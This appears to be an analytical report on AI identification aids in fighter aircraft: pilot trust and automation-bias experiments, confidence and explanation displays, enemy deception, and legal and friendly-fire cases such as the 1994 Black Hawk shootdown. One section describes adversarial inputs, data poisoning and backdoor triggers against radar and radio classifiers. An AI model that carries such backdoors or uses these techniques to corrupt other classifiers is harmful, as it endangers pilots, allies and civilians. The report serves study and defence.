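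Belief that an aid is reliable may be an even weaker predictor of reliance than trust is. People who believe more strongly that an aid is reliable could tend to trust it more, and people who trust it more could tend to rely on it more, even if belief and reliance were uncorrelated.

This is possible because two things that each correlate with a third don't have to correlate with each other. If belief and trust correlate at 0.5, and trust and reliance also correlate at 0.5, the correlation between belief and reliance can be anything from −0.5 to 1. Two people may both believe that an aid is right 80 percent of the time, and one may follow it while the other decides that 80 percent isn't good enough to shoot on. A survey in which pilots rate an AI identification as reliable is therefore poor evidence of how they will use it.

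*Type of automation failure* (2004), a Georgia Tech thesis on decision aids, reports that false alarms reduced people's trust significantly more than misses did, and that people often underestimated an aid's reliability. Even a good classifier can produce many false alarms. In the earlier example with 5 hostile contacts in 100, three out of every eight "hostile" labels were wrong. A pilot who had seen a few of these false alarms might well start to ignore "hostile" labels, including correct ones.

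### Whether expertise protects

Expertise could mean skill at identifying aircraft, knowledge of AI, or experience of real missions. Skill has the clearest effect, since people who did well during practice changed their answers to follow advice less often. But the advice in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment was worthless, so people lost no accuracy by rejecting it. With an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, the same confidence would make them reject many correct labels. Sulistyawati and colleagues found that fighter pilots can also be overconfident when predicting what will happen next.

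The evidence that knowing about AI helps is weaker, because it comes from small differences in one survey and the cadets' results did not support it. Mission experience seems more likely to help. The French aircrew chose the higher-rated source about 80 percent of the time and the students about 70 percent, averaged over the cases where the human or the AI was rated higher. This difference was statistically significant. The pilots in Lyons's study blamed the drone that was at fault.

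In each of these cases the expert had some evidence for judging the machine's output, such as a visible tail, a stated reliability or a drone behaving oddly. Expertise probably protects pilots when they hold evidence that the system has not used. For example, a pilot may know from the briefing that an allied patrol is due back along this route in ten minutes. Without such knowledge, a veteran would probably believe a wrong label on a silent contact 20 miles away as readily as a student would.

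Training can also make operators rely too much on a system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had trained to trust the system, and more of the same training would have made them follow it faster.

### Rare errors, real stakes and fused evidence

The advisers in the two surveys were wrong about half the time. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) cites earlier reviews that found an aid begins to help at about 70 percent reliability, though that figure is an average over very different tasks. An air force would presumably field only aids well above that threshold. An aid that is nearly always right poses a harder problem, because people stop checking it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, concluded that people follow wrong advice significantly more often from an aid that is constantly accurate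 than from one whose accuracy varies. The low rates among the cadets may therefore understate how often people would follow wrong advice from a good aid.

Rare errors are difficult to study because participants see so few of them. If an aid is wrong once in 200 labels, a person who makes 64 decisions, as in the French experiment, has a 73 percent chance of never seeing a wrong one. Each pilot would need to make 2,000 decisions to see ten wrong labels on average. In CAE's simulator, with five tracks in a mission of up to 15 minutes, that could take 100 hours per pilot. Experimenters can save time by making the aid err more often, but then the pilots notice and grow suspicious, which changes the behaviour the experiment was supposed to measure.

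None of the participants risked anything, either, and it isn't clear whether real danger would make them rely on the machine more or less. Marchand and colleagues review several studies in which people relied less on automation as the risk rose. They also describe one by Lyons and Stokes, with 40 people from an air base, in which higher risk made people choose the automated aid more often.

The time pressure also differed. The surveys and the French experiment gave people 5 to 10 seconds to make one decision, with nothing else to do. The pilot in the invented encounter has 35 seconds, but must also fly, listen to the radio and watch other contacts while the aircraft in question gets closer to firing range. CAE added a competing task, steering around fishing boats that turned hostile, but the task may have been too easy to have much effect.

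The largest difference is that the surveys gave people evidence separate from the advice, a picture of the aircraft, so looking at the wings again was a genuine check. Beyond visual range, the fusion software has already used most of the evidence a pilot could recheck, so a second look may make the pilot more confident without making the label any more likely to be right.

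## Experiments on showing confidence and reasons

A second look might be more useful if the display showed the evidence behind a label and the software's confidence in it. Designers call this transparency. In *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, Endsley and Kiris (1993) point out that pilots used to know which sensor a reading came from and what errors that sensor tended to make, so they could judge how far to trust the reading. Software that fuses the readings hides this information. Researchers have tried to restore it, with mixed results, mostly in tasks unrelated to air combat.

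### Fighter pilots with a classification aid

The most relevant experiment, from 2014, was part of the same research as Helldin's Swedish doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*. Fighter pilots classified objects using three versions of a display. The first showed only text about the object. The second added the software's suggested class for the object. The third also showed graphs of the sensor values behind the suggestion, alongside past values and their uncertainty. A pilot might see from such a graph that an object is flying much faster than usual for the suggested class.

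The pilots classified the most objects correctly with the graphs and trusted that version most. But they took longer with either version that included a suggestion than with text alone, and they reported a slightly higher workload with the graphs. Their confidence in their own decisions was about the same throughout. They expected the aid to make them faster after more training with it, but the experiment didn't test this.

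More correct answers and more trust are good signs, but they don't show that the pilots could tell the aid's right suggestions from its wrong ones. If an aid is usually right, a pilot who agrees with it more often will get more answers right. To find out which happened, researchers have to count responses to right and wrong advice separately.

### Reasons and wrong advice

An Australian team did this with a different task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 undergraduates to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, weighing travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and allowing for conditions such as rain along the route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they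 and the aid had been right.

Each participant did 100 missions with a plain display and 100 with one that added graphs of how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. With the graphs, participants accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. But they did not reject wrong advice more often.

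That is surprising, because the graphs revealed the aid's mistakes. If the aid had missed rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. A participant had to compare the graph with the map to notice this. Perhaps few did, because the graph looked complete.

Other experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues review give more reason for concern. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people reject wrong advice less often. In a 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues, participants learned before each set of decisions how reliable the aid was. A fuller explanation helped them catch the aid's mistakes when its reliability was low, but not when it was high. The researchers suspected that people did not examine the explanation closely when they expected the aid to be right, and the same might be true of pilots with a highly reliable identification aid.

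An explanation can also be true and still mislead. Suppose a display labels a contact "hostile" and lists three reasons: it gives no IFF reply, its engines match an enemy type, and it came from the direction of an enemy airfield. All three could be true of an allied jet with a dead transponder and the same type of engines, returning from an attack on that airfield. The list omits any information the software didn't use, such as the fact that an allied patrol was due back along this route. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which explanations led people, including experts in the task, to rely too much on AI.

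Accepting correct advice more often is still a benefit, especially when the advice is a "friendly" label. The evidence that explanations help people catch a wrong "hostile" label is much weaker.

### Showing how sure the system is

Of the 131 students, 67 also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned that these meant 90 and 60 percent, and both figures were accurate. But these students did no better overall than the 64 who saw no confidence information. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice.

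This didn't help because, with only two vehicles to choose from, advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still better than its opposite. Out of 100 recommendations at 60 percent confidence, 60 are right and 40 are wrong, so a student who rejects an extra tenth of each avoids 4 mistakes and makes 6 new ones. Students gain by rejecting such advice only if they have some way of telling which recommendations are wrong.

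McGuirl and Sarter had more success in 2006 with pilots dealing with in-flight icing. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But when the aid had low confidence, it was right only 25 percent of the time. If there are two choices, rejecting 10 more of every 100 such recommendations avoids 7.5 mistakes and adds 2.5, on average. Many of the pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. This works well on average without any understanding of the aid's reasons, but it also means rejecting the advice when it is right.

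A confidence figure is therefore most useful when it changes what people should do. For the students, that would have required a figure below 50 percent. For a pilot, the figure has to cross the threshold for firing, which was about 98 percent in the earlier example. A drop from 99 to 95 percent would change whether that pilot should fire, but a drop from 95 to 70 would not.

Endsley and Kiris compared ways of showing a system's confidence to 45 US Air Force pilots and 45 students. Participants saw still pictures of combat situations, each with three options, such as which targets to attack. A simulated expert system, based on fighter pilots' advice rather than machine learning, gave its confidence in each option as a percentage, a category (high, medium or low), a bar or a rank. A control group saw no confidence information. Pilots and students both decided fastest with categories. But if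 "high" covers everything from 90 to 99 percent, a pilot can't tell whether a contact has passed a 98 percent threshold.

Showing percentages can also slow decisions. Endsley and Kiris describe a 1990 experiment by Selcon in which probabilities sped up decisions only when the options clearly differed. When the options had similar probabilities, people took longer than they did with no probabilities. The delay could be useful if the pilot uses it to ask a controller for a second source, but if there is nobody to ask, the contact gets closer while the pilot gains nothing.

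Confidence figures also failed to help in Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg's (2025) *Transparent systems, opaque results*, where people steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions with advice from an imperfect aid. Participants followed the aid less on harder problems, apparently because it was less reliable on them and they lost trust in it. The researchers had expected them to depend on it more.

Pilots might benefit more from confidence figures than these participants did. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms, which separate a possible problem from a definite one, had helped in earlier experiments where people did two tasks at once. People with little time to check advice may depend more on a signal about which advice to check. Fighter pilots have little time, whereas the students had only one task and 25 seconds to do it.

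### When 90 percent means 60

The experimenters made the students' confidence figures accurate. A figure of 90 percent is accurate if nine in ten of the labels with that figure are right. Zhang and colleagues consider confidence figures more promising than explanations because several studies have found that they improve reliance, but warn that accurate figures are often hard to produce.

Suppose a display marks 100 contacts "hostile, 90 percent", but only 60 are hostile. Suppose also, as the table does, that sparing a hostile contact counts as a loss of 1 and attacking one that isn't hostile counts as a loss of 5. The pilot should then fire if the probability that the contact is hostile is above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

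| For 100 contacts marked "hostile, 90 percent" | If the figure is accurate | If only 60 percent are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile contacts | 90 | 60 |
| Other contacts | 10 | 40 |
| Loss from firing on all of them | 50 | 200 |
| Loss from holding fire on all of them | 90 | 60 |

A pilot who believes the figure fires on all 100, including 40 that aren't hostile. That decision is reasonable given what the display showed, but it leads to a loss of 200, while the loss from holding fire would have been 60. Without any figure, the same pilot might have asked for more evidence.

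A stricter threshold doesn't remove the problem. With the 98 percent threshold, the pilot holds fire at 90 percent and asks for a second source. Suppose that source is independent, has the same error rates as the classifier in the earlier example, and also identifies the contact as hostile. Its label multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by about 31.7, which raises the pilot's estimate from 90 to 99.7 percent, and the pilot fires. But the true probability started at 60 percent, so it rises only to 97.9 percent, just below the threshold. Out of 10,000 such contacts, the pilot would expect about 35 not to be hostile, but about 206 would not be.

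A confidence figure can also be accurate on average but badly wrong for some kinds of contact. Suppose six out of every seven contacts marked 90 percent likely to be hostile send familiar signals, and 95 percent of those six are hostile. The seventh sends signals unlike anything in the training data, and only 60 percent of such contacts are hostile. Overall, 90 percent are hostile, so the figure would look accurate in a test that pooled all the contacts. But if a pilot met mostly unfamiliar signals, perhaps because the enemy had switched to its wartime radar modes, only about 60 percent of the contacts marked 90 percent would be hostile.

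### The time it takes to read

In the invented encounter, the contact gets about 1.4 miles closer for every five seconds spent reading. The classification aid slowed fighter pilots down, while fuller explanations sped the students up. The results differ partly because the pilots were fastest when they had no suggestion to consider, whereas the students had the aid's advice with both displays. The graphs also saved the students from doing arithmetic themselves. An explanation probably saves time when it replaces work the person would have done anyway, and adds time when it only gives them more to look at.

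Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, examined this drawback with 24 US Army aviators at a desktop simulator. The aviators had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a circle on a target and balance fuel tanks, all at the same time. Software estimated their workload and could take over tasks when the workload grew too high. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimate and the thresholds the software was using. The researchers also varied whether the software took over a task by itself or suggested doing so and let the aviator decide. Each aviator flew one ten-minute session with each of the four combinations.

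Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and recommend leaving it off by default. Their averages don't clearly support this. The aviators' average workload rating on a standard 100-point questionnaire was 61.4 without the panel and 61.0 with it, and their scores for monitoring the warning lights were slightly better with it. In the summary, Vogl and colleagues also report better prediction of what would happen next without the panel, but the average prediction scores were 0.29 without it and 0.63 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that showing reasons overloads pilots.

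The result on handing over tasks is more consistent. When the pilots made the decision, they averaged 0.84 on questions about what was going on, compared with 0.64 when the software took over by itself. One of those questions was which tasks the software had recently been doing, which is easier to answer for someone who approved each change, but that knowledge is still useful. In an identification system, the equivalent would be software that proposes changing a label from "unknown" to "hostile" and waits for the pilot to accept. This would take some of the pilot's attention, but the pilot would at least know that the label had changed.

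Vogl and colleagues also suggest showing the reasons on request, so that pilots read them only when they need to. But Endsley and Kiris cite a 1986 simulated flight study by Aretz and colleagues in which having to request an expert system's advice made pilots' overall performance worse. When the advice appeared automatically, they did better than with no advice. The study tested advice rather than reasons, but a pilot would have to divert attention to request either.

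Some of the explanation can come before the flight. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told participants in the instructions which features of the situation the collision-avoidance aid took into account. Participants then followed the aid more and performed better, without having to read anything extra while they steered. A squadron briefing could do the same by explaining, for example, that the identification software relies heavily on engine patterns and that an ally flies a type with the same engines. The briefing couldn't tell the pilot whether a particular label was based on an engine pattern.

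The display could also show evidence as it comes in, before the AI offers a label that the pilot might then defend. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with 32 professional pilots who had to choose an alternative airport after an emergency. One version of their system recommended airports once the emergency had begun. Another made no recommendations but flagged possible problems, such as a wet runway, at nearby airports throughout the flight. With these hints, pilots thought more about matters that the system didn't cover, and when they had both the hints and the recommendations, they decided faster.

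In the invented encounter, the label changes nearly 80 seconds after the fighter's first radar contact. A display that showed each piece of evidence during that time would let the pilot form an opinion before seeing the software's conclusion. Researchers could test in a combat simulator whether this would help a pilot reject a wrong label. *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat* (Bunting, Selcon and colleagues, 1997) describes a suitable method, in which military pilots fought one another beyond visual range with three versions of a fused display. To test identification this way, researchers could add an allied aircraft with a confident, well-explained "hostile" label and count how many pilots fired on it.

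## Enemy deception of identification systems

On 2 January 1967, US Air Force F-4 fighters flew towards Hanoi disguised as F-105s, the less manoeuvrable aircraft that did most of the bombing of North Vietnam. The North Vietnamese had about 16 modern MiG-21 fighters, which their ground controllers sent up against F-105s loaded with bombs while avoiding less favourable fights. American rules forbade attacks on the MiGs' airfields, so Colonel Robin Olds planned the operation, called Bolo, to lure them into the air. No AI was involved, and people on the ground used radar and radio evidence to identify incoming aircraft.

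According to the U.S. Air Force's official history, the F-4s copied the F-105s' refuelling areas, approach routes, altitudes, speeds and style of radio talk. They also carried the F-105s' jamming pods for the first time. North Vietnamese missile operators had come to recognise the pod's signal as unique to the F-105, according to the Air Force's Air Education and Training Command.

The MiGs came up through a layer of cloud, expecting bombers. Twelve F-4s fought them and claimed seven shot down without loss, although Vietnamese records reportedly show five MiGs lost.

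The disguise had at least one flaw. The official history says the F-4s used F-105 call signs, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MiG Sweep* (1998) reports that the flights were named after cars, to Olds's dismay. The official history's own combat reports support the magazine, calling the second flight "Ford". Antuña points out in *Operation BOLO Research Paper* that nobody had checked how the pod's signal would look coming from an F-4, either. Antuña also argues that it is easier to deceive people by fitting their expectations than by changing them, which may be why the flaws didn't matter.

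### Why the inference failed

The controllers had six cues that matched F-105s: route, altitude, speed, refuelling area, radio talk and pod signal. If the cues were independent and each was ten times as common in F-105 formations as in ordinary F-4 formations, together they would favour F-105s over ordinary F-4s by a million to one.

But the six cues could not rule out F-4s in disguise, which would show all six too. If the controllers had thought beforehand that one such formation in 50 might be a trap, they should have thought the same after checking every cue. The pod was the most convincing evidence because only F-105s had carried it, but the Americans could move it to another aircraft.

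The inference was still reasonable, since the controllers had presumably not seen this trick before. A good look at the aircraft would have exposed the trick, but cloud hid them from the ground.

The Americans also had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Olds's flight arrived first and had permission to fire on anything it met, because no other friendly aircraft was due there yet. The MiGs were late, so Olds cancelled that permission before the second flight arrived. The second flight's leader, Colonel Daniel James, then hesitated when his crewman warned of a MiG behind them, because he thought it might be one of Olds's aircraft.

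### Where false evidence can enter

Enemies still use decoys and imitated signals. A decoy is a cheap aircraft or device that reflects or transmits radio energy like something more valuable. The fighter's sensors measure the signal correctly, but the software misidentifies its source. An enemy might also imitate a friendly aircraft, for example by copying an IFF reply.

False reports can also arrive over a data link. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a hypothetical legal case from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, hackers alter a system that tracks friendly forces. The pilots receive conflicting information and suspend their attack, as their rules require, which leads to heavy casualties on their own side. Making the pilots doubt the true report was enough to stop the attack, even if they didn't believe the false one.

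An enemy can also look for inputs that exploit the patterns a classifier has learned. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier identified as a rifle with about 90 percent certainty. The object looked like a turtle to people, but the classifier still identified it as a rifle when the object was rotated.

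Ordinary accuracy figures are less reassuring when an enemy is trying to deceive the system. A classifier may misidentify only one signal in 1,000 by accident, but an enemy who finds that signal can transmit it every time.

Finally, an enemy can corrupt the examples a model learns from, a technique called data poisoning. In its most elaborate form, a backdoor, the model works normally until it receives a particular trigger. Kwik compares this to soldiers whose instructors were secretly induced to teach them to rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet. Their commander wouldn't notice the problem if no earlier mission had involved such a room. Ordinary test recordings can likewise miss a backdoor if they don't contain the trigger.

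### Laboratory results and combat

Researchers have studied attacks on radar and radio classifiers but not, as far as is publicly known, on any fighter's identification system. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical changes to a target that cause models to misidentify it in synthetic aperture radar images, which are detailed pictures that a moving radar builds up. The attack's fooling rate was 99.2 percent when the attacker fully knew the viewing angles, but fell to 37.0 percent when the attacker designed it with examples from directions 90 degrees apart.

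An enemy usually can't choose the direction from which a fighter's radar will approach, so the lower figure is probably the better guide, though it would still be a serious failure rate. But the researchers ran the test in simulation and left better attacks on unknown models to future work. An enemy may not have a copy of the model in the fighter, and an attack that works against one model may not work against another.

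Radio signals are closer to the evidence in Lockheed's F-35 test. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that recognises how a radio signal carries information. The trigger is part of the transmitted signal, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the receiver to activate it. But the attack depends on corrupted training examples with false labels. The model also identifies a type of transmission, which is easier than identifying whose aircraft sent it.

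Crafted inputs have worked outside the laboratory. Kwik describes a 2019 test in which the Chinese company Tencent used a pattern on a roadside television screen to make passing Teslas switch on their windscreen wipers. But no public account describes an enemy using a crafted input or poisoned data against a fighter's identification system in combat. Such a case could be secret, and few fighters are known to have carried a learned model that an enemy could attack. Air forces have long imitated flight patterns to deceive enemies. In July 1970, for example, four Israeli Mirages flew so close together that they looked like one reconnaissance aircraft on radar. They drew Soviet-flown MiGs over Egypt into an ambush that destroyed five of the MiGs.

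### When several sources agree

Sensor fusion makes deception harder if the enemy has to fool each source separately. Suppose the enemy has a 40 percent chance of fooling any one source. The table compares three independent sources with three labels that are all based on the same signal.

| Result of the deception | Three independent sources | Three labels from one signal |
|---|---|---|
| No source is fooled | 21.6% | 60% |
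| Some are fooled, so the sources disagree | 72% | 0% |
| All three are fooled | 6.4% | 40% |

Using three independent sources cuts the chance of deceiving all of them from 40 to 6.4 percent. Their labels also disagree in 72 percent of attempts, and good software can show that disagreement to the pilot. When all three labels come from one signal, a failed deception goes unnoticed, while a successful one produces three apparent confirmations of a label the enemy chose, which is the same fault as counting one label twice.

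Sources whose accidental errors are independent may still fail together when an enemy tries to fool them. A faulty radar has no effect on a radio receiver, but an enemy planner can prepare false evidence for each sensor, as Olds did. The true chance of fooling all three would then lie between 6.4 and 40 percent, depending on how hard the remaining cues are to copy.

The F-35's rule of sending only its own measurements doesn't remove this danger, because two jets with the same learned model will probably misread an imitated signal in the same way. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article, warns that one misclassification could recur wherever the same model runs. Kwik similarly warns that backdoors could briefly give an enemy influence over a whole fleet.

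An additional source of information helps more against deception if the enemy needs a different method to defeat it. For example, an uncrewed aircraft flying well to one side might show that a supposed fighter is far too small. *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, predicts that such aircraft will help filter out deception. But it warns that enemy signals can contaminate the data these aircraft send, and that a pilot supervising several of them may not notice in time.

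Conflicting labels can also help an enemy, because pilots who see them all day may stop looking at any labels, including the correct ones. Kwik describes a strategy of causing errors at random until the other side loses faith in its system and switches it off.

### Retraining on signals the enemy supplies

Rapid retraining would be most useful against a trick that an enemy repeats. Once engineers had established that a signal came from a decoy, they could retrain the system to recognize it, and the enemy would soon need a new trick.

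An enemy that has learned to distrust one false signal may still believe a new one. After Operation Bolo, North Vietnamese controllers knew that apparent F-105s might be F-4s, but they had not learned to suspect a lone reconnaissance aircraft. On 5 January, two F-4s flew close together along a reconnaissance route so that radar operators would take them for one unarmed aircraft. This drew no response, but when the F-4s tried again on the 6th, four MiGs came up and the F-4s claimed two.

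Retraining also lets the enemy influence the model, because the model learns from signals the enemy transmits. The main safeguard is correct labelling, and Lockheed's test used an automated tool for that step. Human labelling is not a complete safeguard either. Kwik notes that the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to label data for its drones.

Small Wars Journal recommends that defence contracts require a verifiable record of where training data came from and who handled it. The Lieber Institute article on uncrewed aircraft recommends a new legal review whenever a system is trained on new data, and operational tests after each major update. These checks would take far longer than the minutes that Lockheed reports for retraining. One compromise would be to let a quick update change "hostile" to "unknown" immediately, but require confirmation from a second source before any change to "hostile".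 That would reduce the risk of firing on a friendly aircraft, though a real enemy might go unlabelled for longer.

### Ruse and perfidy

The law of war allows a great deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking the law of war. The article bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, while intending to betray that belief. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty and dispute which kinds of harm the ban covers.

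Bolo was a lawful ruse by this definition. The North Vietnamese mistook one kind of warplane for another, and the law allowed them to attack either.

A false friendly IFF reply is probably a ruse as well. A pilot who receives it holds fire to spare an ally, not because the law protects the other aircraft from attack. Kwik quotes the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, a non-binding expert statement of the law, which lists "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy" among lawful ruses. A deception can still break another rule, and Price (2020) gives improper use of the enemy's uniform as an example.

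Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy. Price points out that civilians need no emblem to be protected, so a fighter can feign that status by following an airline route and sending an airliner's transponder code. If an enemy pilot holds fire because of the disguise and the fighter's pilot then shoots him down and kills him, that is killing by perfidy, which Article 37 bans. If the fighter uses the disguise just to escape, the ban does not apply, because it covers only perfidy that kills, injures or captures someone. Kwik calls this "simple perfidy" and considers it harmful too, because it undermines the protection of real civilians.

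It is less clear whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Kwik's 2024 article prefers the view that Article 37 is about deceiving people, since a machine only executes its programming. He later co-wrote the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), which takes a broader view. In its scenario, uncrewed vehicles send humanitarian transponder codes, and an enemy AI system classifies them as a medical convoy and withholds fire. The vehicles then release armed drones that kill people. The 2026 article would treat this as perfidy because the false signal led the system to do what the law requires.

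The broader view is the more convincing interpretation of the rule's purpose. Under the narrower view, a force whose software reliably spared medical vehicles would be easier to attack than one whose software ignored their protected status, so armed forces would have a reason to remove that safeguard. The narrower view is closer to the treaty's wording, which refers to confidence and belief. The dispute matters less in a crewed fighter, where the false label also deceives the pilot.

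Intent is harder to establish with a signal crafted to fool a classifier than with an airliner's code. An enemy may only want the classifier to return something other than "fighter", without knowing that it will return "airliner". In that case the enemy fighter gets the same protection as it would from an airliner's code, but it is doubtful that the enemy meant to abuse civilian status.

### A signal that makes an airliner look hostile

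Suppose a country transmits a signal that makes the AI in an enemy fighter label a nearby airliner "hostile", and the pilot shoots the airliner down. This doesn't fit the definition of perfidy, which involves inviting an enemy to believe falsely that the law requires protection, because the signal made the pilot believe that a protected aircraft was a target. The main legal question is whether a country that sends such a signal, but fires no weapon itself, has carried out an attack.

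If the deceiving side wanted the airliner shot down, its responsibility is fairly clear. The 2020 *Oslo Manual*, another expert statement of the law, holds people responsible when they deliberately cause an enemy's weapon to strike a target they have chosen. Kwik agrees, arguing that the deceiver has attacked civilians, which Additional Protocol I forbids, and may have committed a war crime.

The hard case is when the deceiver only wants to keep enemy missiles away from its own fighters. It doesn't want them to hit an airliner, but it knows that airliners use the area. Kwik gives a precedent from the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to have homes destroyed.

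Under the *Oslo Manual*, a deceiver who only foresees that a weapon will strike indiscriminately may break the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, but the duties of an attacker fall only on the side that fires. Those duties include weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and taking all feasible precautions, such as waiting until an airliner has left. Kwik would place them on the deceiver as well.

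Kwik's main reason is that even a careful user may be unable to detect a crafted signal before it takes effect. If only the side that fires has an attacker's duties, the one party that knows about the danger has the weaker obligations. This argument is strong in the airliner case, but it could go too far if it covered every decoy or smokescreen that might send a missile somewhere unexpected. Kwik therefore limits it to violence the deceiver can foresee. Under his test, someone who triggers a backdoor as an airliner passes has probably launched an attack, while someone who corrupts training data months beforehand, without knowing where the model will be used, probably has not.

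In all these cases, the side that fired must still verify targets and monitor its systems for deception it could reasonably detect, even if the enemy has broken the law. The individual pilot's guilt is a separate matter.

A deceiver's intent would be difficult to prove. It has to be inferred mostly from how the deception worked, and Kwik suggests that a precisely timed backdoor would be good evidence of a deliberate choice. But the country whose pilot shot down the airliner would hold the records of what the AI received and displayed. That country would have an interest in blaming an enemy signal, and outsiders could not easily check its claim unless it released the records.

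## Three cases of pilots who fired on their own side

American pilots killed people on their own side in Iraq in 1994, in Afghanistan in 2002 and in Iraq again in 2003. Each time, the pilots believed something false about the target. No enemy had deceived them, and no AI was involved. The US military charged ten officers over the first two attacks and none over the third. Only one of the ten, an airborne controller, stood trial, and the court acquitted him.

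### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The F-15s were the first fighters into the zone that day, sent to check it for hostile aircraft. The Black Hawks were already inside, carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The day's flying schedule listed the helicopters but gave no times for them. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, examines the shootdown and the Air Force's response.

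As the F-15s approached the zone, the lead pilot asked the command officer aboard the AWACS for any new information, and there was none. The lead pilot then twice reported a low, slow contact. The first time, the controller replied that his radar showed nothing there. The second time, the controller said he now had a contact there too. He didn't mention the Black Hawks, although the AWACS crew had acknowledged their take-off half an hour earlier. The crew had removed the friendly symbols from its screens a minute before the lead pilot's first report because the controller thought the helicopters had landed.

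The AWACS was also receiving IFF replies from the helicopters. According to GAO, the replies began about seven minutes before the shootdown, came more often over the next three minutes and then were continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

The F-15 pilots got no steady reply. The helicopters were sending the code for flights outside the zone in one IFF mode, and the president of the Air Force's investigating board blamed the missing reply on that. GAO disagreed because, with the settings the lead pilot described, some of his checks should have produced a reply regardless of the code. Nobody has established why they didn't.

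There may have been a reply in the encrypted mode. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said his first check had been positive. Nine days later, he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an "anomaly" in his equipment. Even one second of a valid encrypted reply was a good reason to find out more before firing.

The pilots then flew down to look. The lead pilot passed the helicopters at about 450 knots and 1,000 feet to one side, and looked at them for three or four seconds. His wingman was further away and looked at them for two or three. The Black Hawks had American flags on their doors, noses, bellies and external fuel tanks, but the board concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have seen any markings at those speeds and distances. The fuel tanks hung from small wings, much as weapons do on the Hind, a Soviet-designed attack helicopter that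 Iraq flew.

The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters as Hinds. He later told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag and assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though they could have been Syrian or Iranian.

The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. The board thought that the lead pilot had reasonably taken the answer as a second identification. If so, he counted one identification as two, much as fusion software does when it receives its own label back over a data link. The wingman was also the squadron commander, which may have made his answer more reassuring.

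The pilots had plenty of time. The helicopters were flying away from the area where the coalition was protecting Kurdish civilians and threatened nobody. The mission director said the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the no-fly zone. Standing orders also required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the command officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop it. The pilots spoke to the controller instead. The command officer heard them but did not intervene, and later testified that he had no idea they would act so quickly. The lead pilot fired about two minutes after calling the helicopters Hinds.

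The reason they hurried is disputed. The task force's commander blamed rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only fighter shootdown and were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The lead pilot told GAO that his main worries during the pass were ground fire, hitting the ground and a possible threat from other aircraft. Those worries justify a short look but not the decision to fire after it. The wingman said in hindsight that they should have made another pass.

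### Eight officers charged, one tried

The Air Force investigated 14 officers over the shootdown and charged eight. The pilots' own wing commander investigated their actions. He listed involuntary manslaughter as a possible offence for both pilots, but charged only the wingman, with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty.

Air Force leaders did not explicitly say why the lead pilot, who made the original mistake, escaped charges. A likely reason is that he had been sure of his identification, whereas the board found that the wingman had been unable to identify the helicopters and hadn't said so.

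A military judge then examined the case against the wingman at a pretrial hearing, where the lead pilot testified under immunity. The judge concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman said "Tally two", and that this announcement relieved the wingman of his duty to identify the helicopters independently. The Air Force dropped the charges and gave both pilots letters of reprimand. No court considered whether either pilot had been criminally careless.

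Five officers aboard the AWACS were also charged, all with dereliction of duty. The officer who investigated them had also considered negligent homicide, but rejected it because the pilots' misidentification was "an independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". That reasoning is doubtful, because identifying unknown aircraft was one of the AWACS crew's tasks, and a fighter pilot's mistake is a foreseeable result of doing it badly.

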